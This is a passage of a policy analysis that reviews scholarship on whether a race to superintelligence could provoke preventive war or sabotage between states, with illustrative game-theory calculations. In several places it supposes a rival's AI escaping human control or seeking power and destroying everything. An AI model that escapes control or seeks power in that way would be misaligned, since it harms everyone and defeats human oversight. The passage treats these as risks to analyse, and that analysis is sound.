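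*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a rival's superintelligent AI could threaten other states' survival. If the rival loses control of it, every state is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it could gain a "strategic monopoly", which would cancel other states' nuclear deterrents and leave them subject to its will. The paper compares the possible imbalance to that between the Conquistadors and the Aztecs. It also notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

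Hendrycks and colleagues thus assume, as in the second case, a very large shift in power that might never reverse and an attack that does little damage because sabotage is relatively easy. They hope that their strategy will lead to "unprecedented prosperity", but that prospect plays no part in a state's decision to sabotage, because a state that fears for its survival acts however rich it expects the future to be.

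Their forecast is about preventive action in general, while Burdette and Demelash's is about war. Both could be right if states often sabotaged one another's projects without fighting openly.

Sabotage is less destructive than war and usually achieves less. Delaying a lasting 40-point shift by one period would be worth about 4% of all later wealth, assuming a δ of 0.9 and no growth. A 7% chance of provoking a war that destroyed 60% of everything would cancel that gain. The state would also face the same choice in the next period.

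MAIM is meant to work mainly as a threat, and a richer future makes threats of sabotage less effective. Suppose a state would gain 100 from dominance and lose an investment of 30 if its rivals disabled the project. It would give up the project only if it thought the chance of sabotage was above 77%. If growth raised the prize to 1,000 and the investment stayed the same, the chance would have to exceed 97%.

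### Objections to MAIM

Mazarr doubts that the threat would be credible, since crippling the other country's AI would require nuclear weapons. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the attack. Each side would therefore have a reason to hurry and would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough. He and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

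Mazarr also thinks MAIM is based on a misreading of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless. MAIM instead requires each side to be ready to strike first.

His own proposal of mutual restraint and resilience depends on a different forecast of how AI will develop. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and he expects its discoveries to take years to produce practical advantages. No single moment would then allow one country to dominate the rest.

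If he is right, Δ is small at any given time and an attack would prevent little. But a slow shift can still lead to war if it continues long enough and the great wealth comes only at the end. Mazarr's plan partly addresses this danger, because it calls for investing enough in AI to keep the United States from falling decisively behind.

The two strategies differ on how damaging an attack should be. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building AI infrastructure far from population centres, which would keep an attack from killing many civilians. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that a state can make its threat of retaliation more believable by putting possible targets near civilians, because an attack would then seem more likely to escalate. Building far from civilians therefore reduces the damage from an attack but also weakens one of the attacker's reasons for restraint.

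Retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is already behind. Mueller compares such a state to a chess player who would gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen. The leader would have to threaten something worse than damage to the attacker's AI, and the attacker might doubt that the leader would carry out such a threat after a limited act of sabotage. An attacker that expected to remain unidentified might not fear retaliation at all.

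### The danger of losing control

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a country racing to superintelligence might lose the race, start a war or lose control of its AI. They draw on international relations theory and AI safety research, and give no probability of preventive war. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over apparently harmless activity by a nuclear-armed rival, but think the danger would be much greater if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

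Their paper assumes that a war could become nuclear and leaves open whether a lead would last. It mentions growth as a possible cause of peace but does not weigh this against the greater value of dominance. It does, however, call any analysis that ignores loss of control "drastically incomplete".

The calculation can include the danger that the rival's AI escapes control and destroys everything. Suppose a war would be certain to prevent this. In the first case, fighting secures 35% of later wealth on average and the best credible peace secures up to 58%, so the state would choose even this ruinous war if it put the chance of escape above about 40%.

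That conclusion holds only if the attacker is the safer developer. If its own AI would be just as likely to escape, the danger lowers the value of war and peace by the same proportion, and peace remains better. A state that attacked a rival and then rushed to finish its own superintelligence would be no safer.

Leaders may easily convince themselves that their own programme is the responsible one, and there is no reliable estimate of the risk against which to check that belief. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The question did not cover how often such AI would escape control, or whether one country's AI would be safer than another's.

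Hendrycks and colleagues also fear losing control, but they want states to enforce restraint by threatening sabotage. Rendall and colleagues prefer safety research and cooperation, and they see no sign yet that China is determined to race. If they are right about China, these threats might provoke the race they were meant to prevent.

### What leaders believe about the shift

Mueller argues that for war to occur, AI must first give leaders a motive to attack, and deterrence must then fail. He concentrates on deterrence because discussions of AI and stability often concentrate on motive. In the past, states were often hostile to each other but rarely went to war. Mueller sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous.

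Mueller expects deterrence to work best against major wars, which leaders will probably avoid because they would obviously be very destructive. Leaders might still try limited or hidden attacks, which look less damaging, and one of these might grow into a larger war. He sets aside the possibility that AI takes control of weapons and starts a war, which he considers unlikely in the near term.

Mueller gives leaders' expectations about permanence more weight than the facts. He does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks countries will then need more than a few years to build it into their economies and armed forces. But a rival might act on bolder forecasts than his, so he advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI will do for its military power. He admits that companies have more influence over these expectations than the US government does, and have strong incentives to attract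 investors with bold predictions.

The value of the future enters Mueller's argument indirectly. Protecting AI projects costs money and may slow them down, and he observes that delays look more serious to a country that highly values being first. Expected wealth could therefore lead a government to leave its projects exposed, which would make an attack on them cheaper and more likely to succeed.

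Chinese leaders do not currently seem to expect sudden defeat. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and think the spread of AI through the economy matters as much as the best models. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS of how states might deter one another from building superintelligence, suggests that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence.

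IAPS also expects China to follow American progress closely through espionage, so Chinese leaders would probably not stay badly mistaken about it. Accurate intelligence could calm them if the American lead were small, but it would give them good reason for alarm if the lead were large and growing.

Two other contributors to Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, expect the major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time. They also expect leaders to be less inclined to take dramatic action because they would be unsure how large any lead was or how long it would last. Sarah Kreps, however, regards a long period of uncertainty as the main danger, because states could misjudge their rivals' capabilities. In the calculation, uncertainty lowers the expected shift for a leader who suspects that the forecasts are exaggerated and raises it for one who would otherwise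 have assumed that nothing important would change.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised a simulated National Security Advisor on an AI emergency. Those who believed that being first gave an advantage called for a more aggressive response. This agrees with the theory, but people who already favour a firm response may also be quicker to believe in such an advantage. The participants also ran no personal risk by recommending an aggressive response.

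### Models that put a value on the prize

Most of these assessments discuss the future's value in words, but *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) makes it an explicit number. In its model, two countries each choose to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by taking less care. The first to succeed receives A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers catastrophes such as misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

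Two countries that make the same choice have an equal chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. Accelerating while the other country does not therefore pays if

(0.5−x)(A−B) > c.

When this holds, each country accelerates whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. When c is larger, mutual restraint becomes stable. But mutual acceleration remains stable, so the countries still need some way to assure each other that they will hold back.

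Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. Accelerating then gains 12, so a cost of 15 is enough to support restraint. If growth multiplies both prizes by ten, accelerating gains 120 and a cost of 15 is no longer enough. If the cost also rises tenfold, to 150, restraint is stable again. As in the calculation about war, growth doesn't affect this choice if it multiplies the prize and the danger by the same factor.

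Sharing helps in this model because it reduces the difference between A and B. If the country in second place received 90 instead of 40, accelerating would gain only 2. This supports Drexler's case for cooperation as long as that country can count on its share.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds. Each round has a probability p of ending without AGI, and in that case both countries earn something from their progress so far. Restraint is stable if the careful strategy earns enough more than the accelerated one in these ordinary rounds. The extra amount must be greater than

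[(1−p)/p] × [(0.5−x)(A−B) − c].

With the same prizes and a cost of 10, the careful strategy must earn about 0.2 more per round if p is 0.9, and 2 more if p is 0.5, so restraint becomes harder as AGI gets closer. If both prizes and the cost were ten times larger but ordinary earnings stayed the same, the required amounts would be about 2.2 and 20. Today's benefits become too small to offset the final prize, as today's pie does in Powell's model.

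The model describes a race and doesn't include attacking as a separate choice. War appears only as part of c, and any lasting dominance is part of A. Abraham and colleagues also assume that the two countries have the same interests and agree about the risks, but a country that was falling behind might see a much smaller B than its rival did.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, comes closer to preventive action by including sabotage. In his basic model of the United States and China, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. The model therefore predicts mutual sabotage even though it includes growth. Each country loses from this, but would lose more if it alone held back.

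Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse and AI that pursues the wrong goals. In both RAND models, shared danger supports restraint more reliably than shared wealth does.

Other game theorists are more optimistic. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In the terms of Abraham and colleagues, restraint is rational only if the shared danger outweighs the advantage of racing and there is enough verification for each country to expect the other to hold back.

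### Why the assessments disagree

The next table compares the assumptions behind five of these works.

| Assessment | Destruction | Control of AI | Permanence | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Limited, since sabotage is relatively easy | Losing it endangers every state | A monopoly could be permanent | Not weighed |
| Mazarr | Nuclear, if an attack is to cripple a rival | A growing danger that calls for resilience | No sudden or complete monopoly | Not weighed |
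| Rendall and colleagues | Possibly nuclear | Humans could lose it for good | Uncertain | A possible cause of peace |
| Mueller | High in a major war, lower in limited attacks | Set aside | Depends on what leaders expect | Makes delay seem more costly |
| Abraham and colleagues | Part of c | Part of c | Part of A | A and B |

Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with Mazarr mainly about how much an attack on a rival's AI would destroy and how long the rival's advantage would last. Either difference could reverse the conclusion. If the attack destroyed 30% of everything, the result in the second case would fall from +0.33 to −0.02. If the attack still destroyed little but the rival's advantage lasted only one period, the result would be −0.01.

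Further evidence could settle part of this dispute. Data on how fast AI capabilities spread between countries could help estimate how long a lead would last. Wargames and studies of past crises may help show how often limited attacks escalate, though no past crisis involved two nuclear powers striking each other's most valuable industry.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) look for measures that would be useful whoever is right. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. A more resilient industry would make an attack on American AI less rewarding. Countermeasures would limit what the United States could lose by coming second, which would weaken its own motive for preventive war. A rival might still worry that these countermeasures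 would also protect the United States from retaliation.

None of the five works in the table estimates how expected growth changes both the prize and the loss. Abraham and colleagues come closest. They treat A and c as independent but suggest that later research could link them. If growth raised the prizes to 1,000 and 400 and x stayed at 0.3, restraint would need a shared loss of more than 120, so the result would depend on whether growth also raised the loss above that level.
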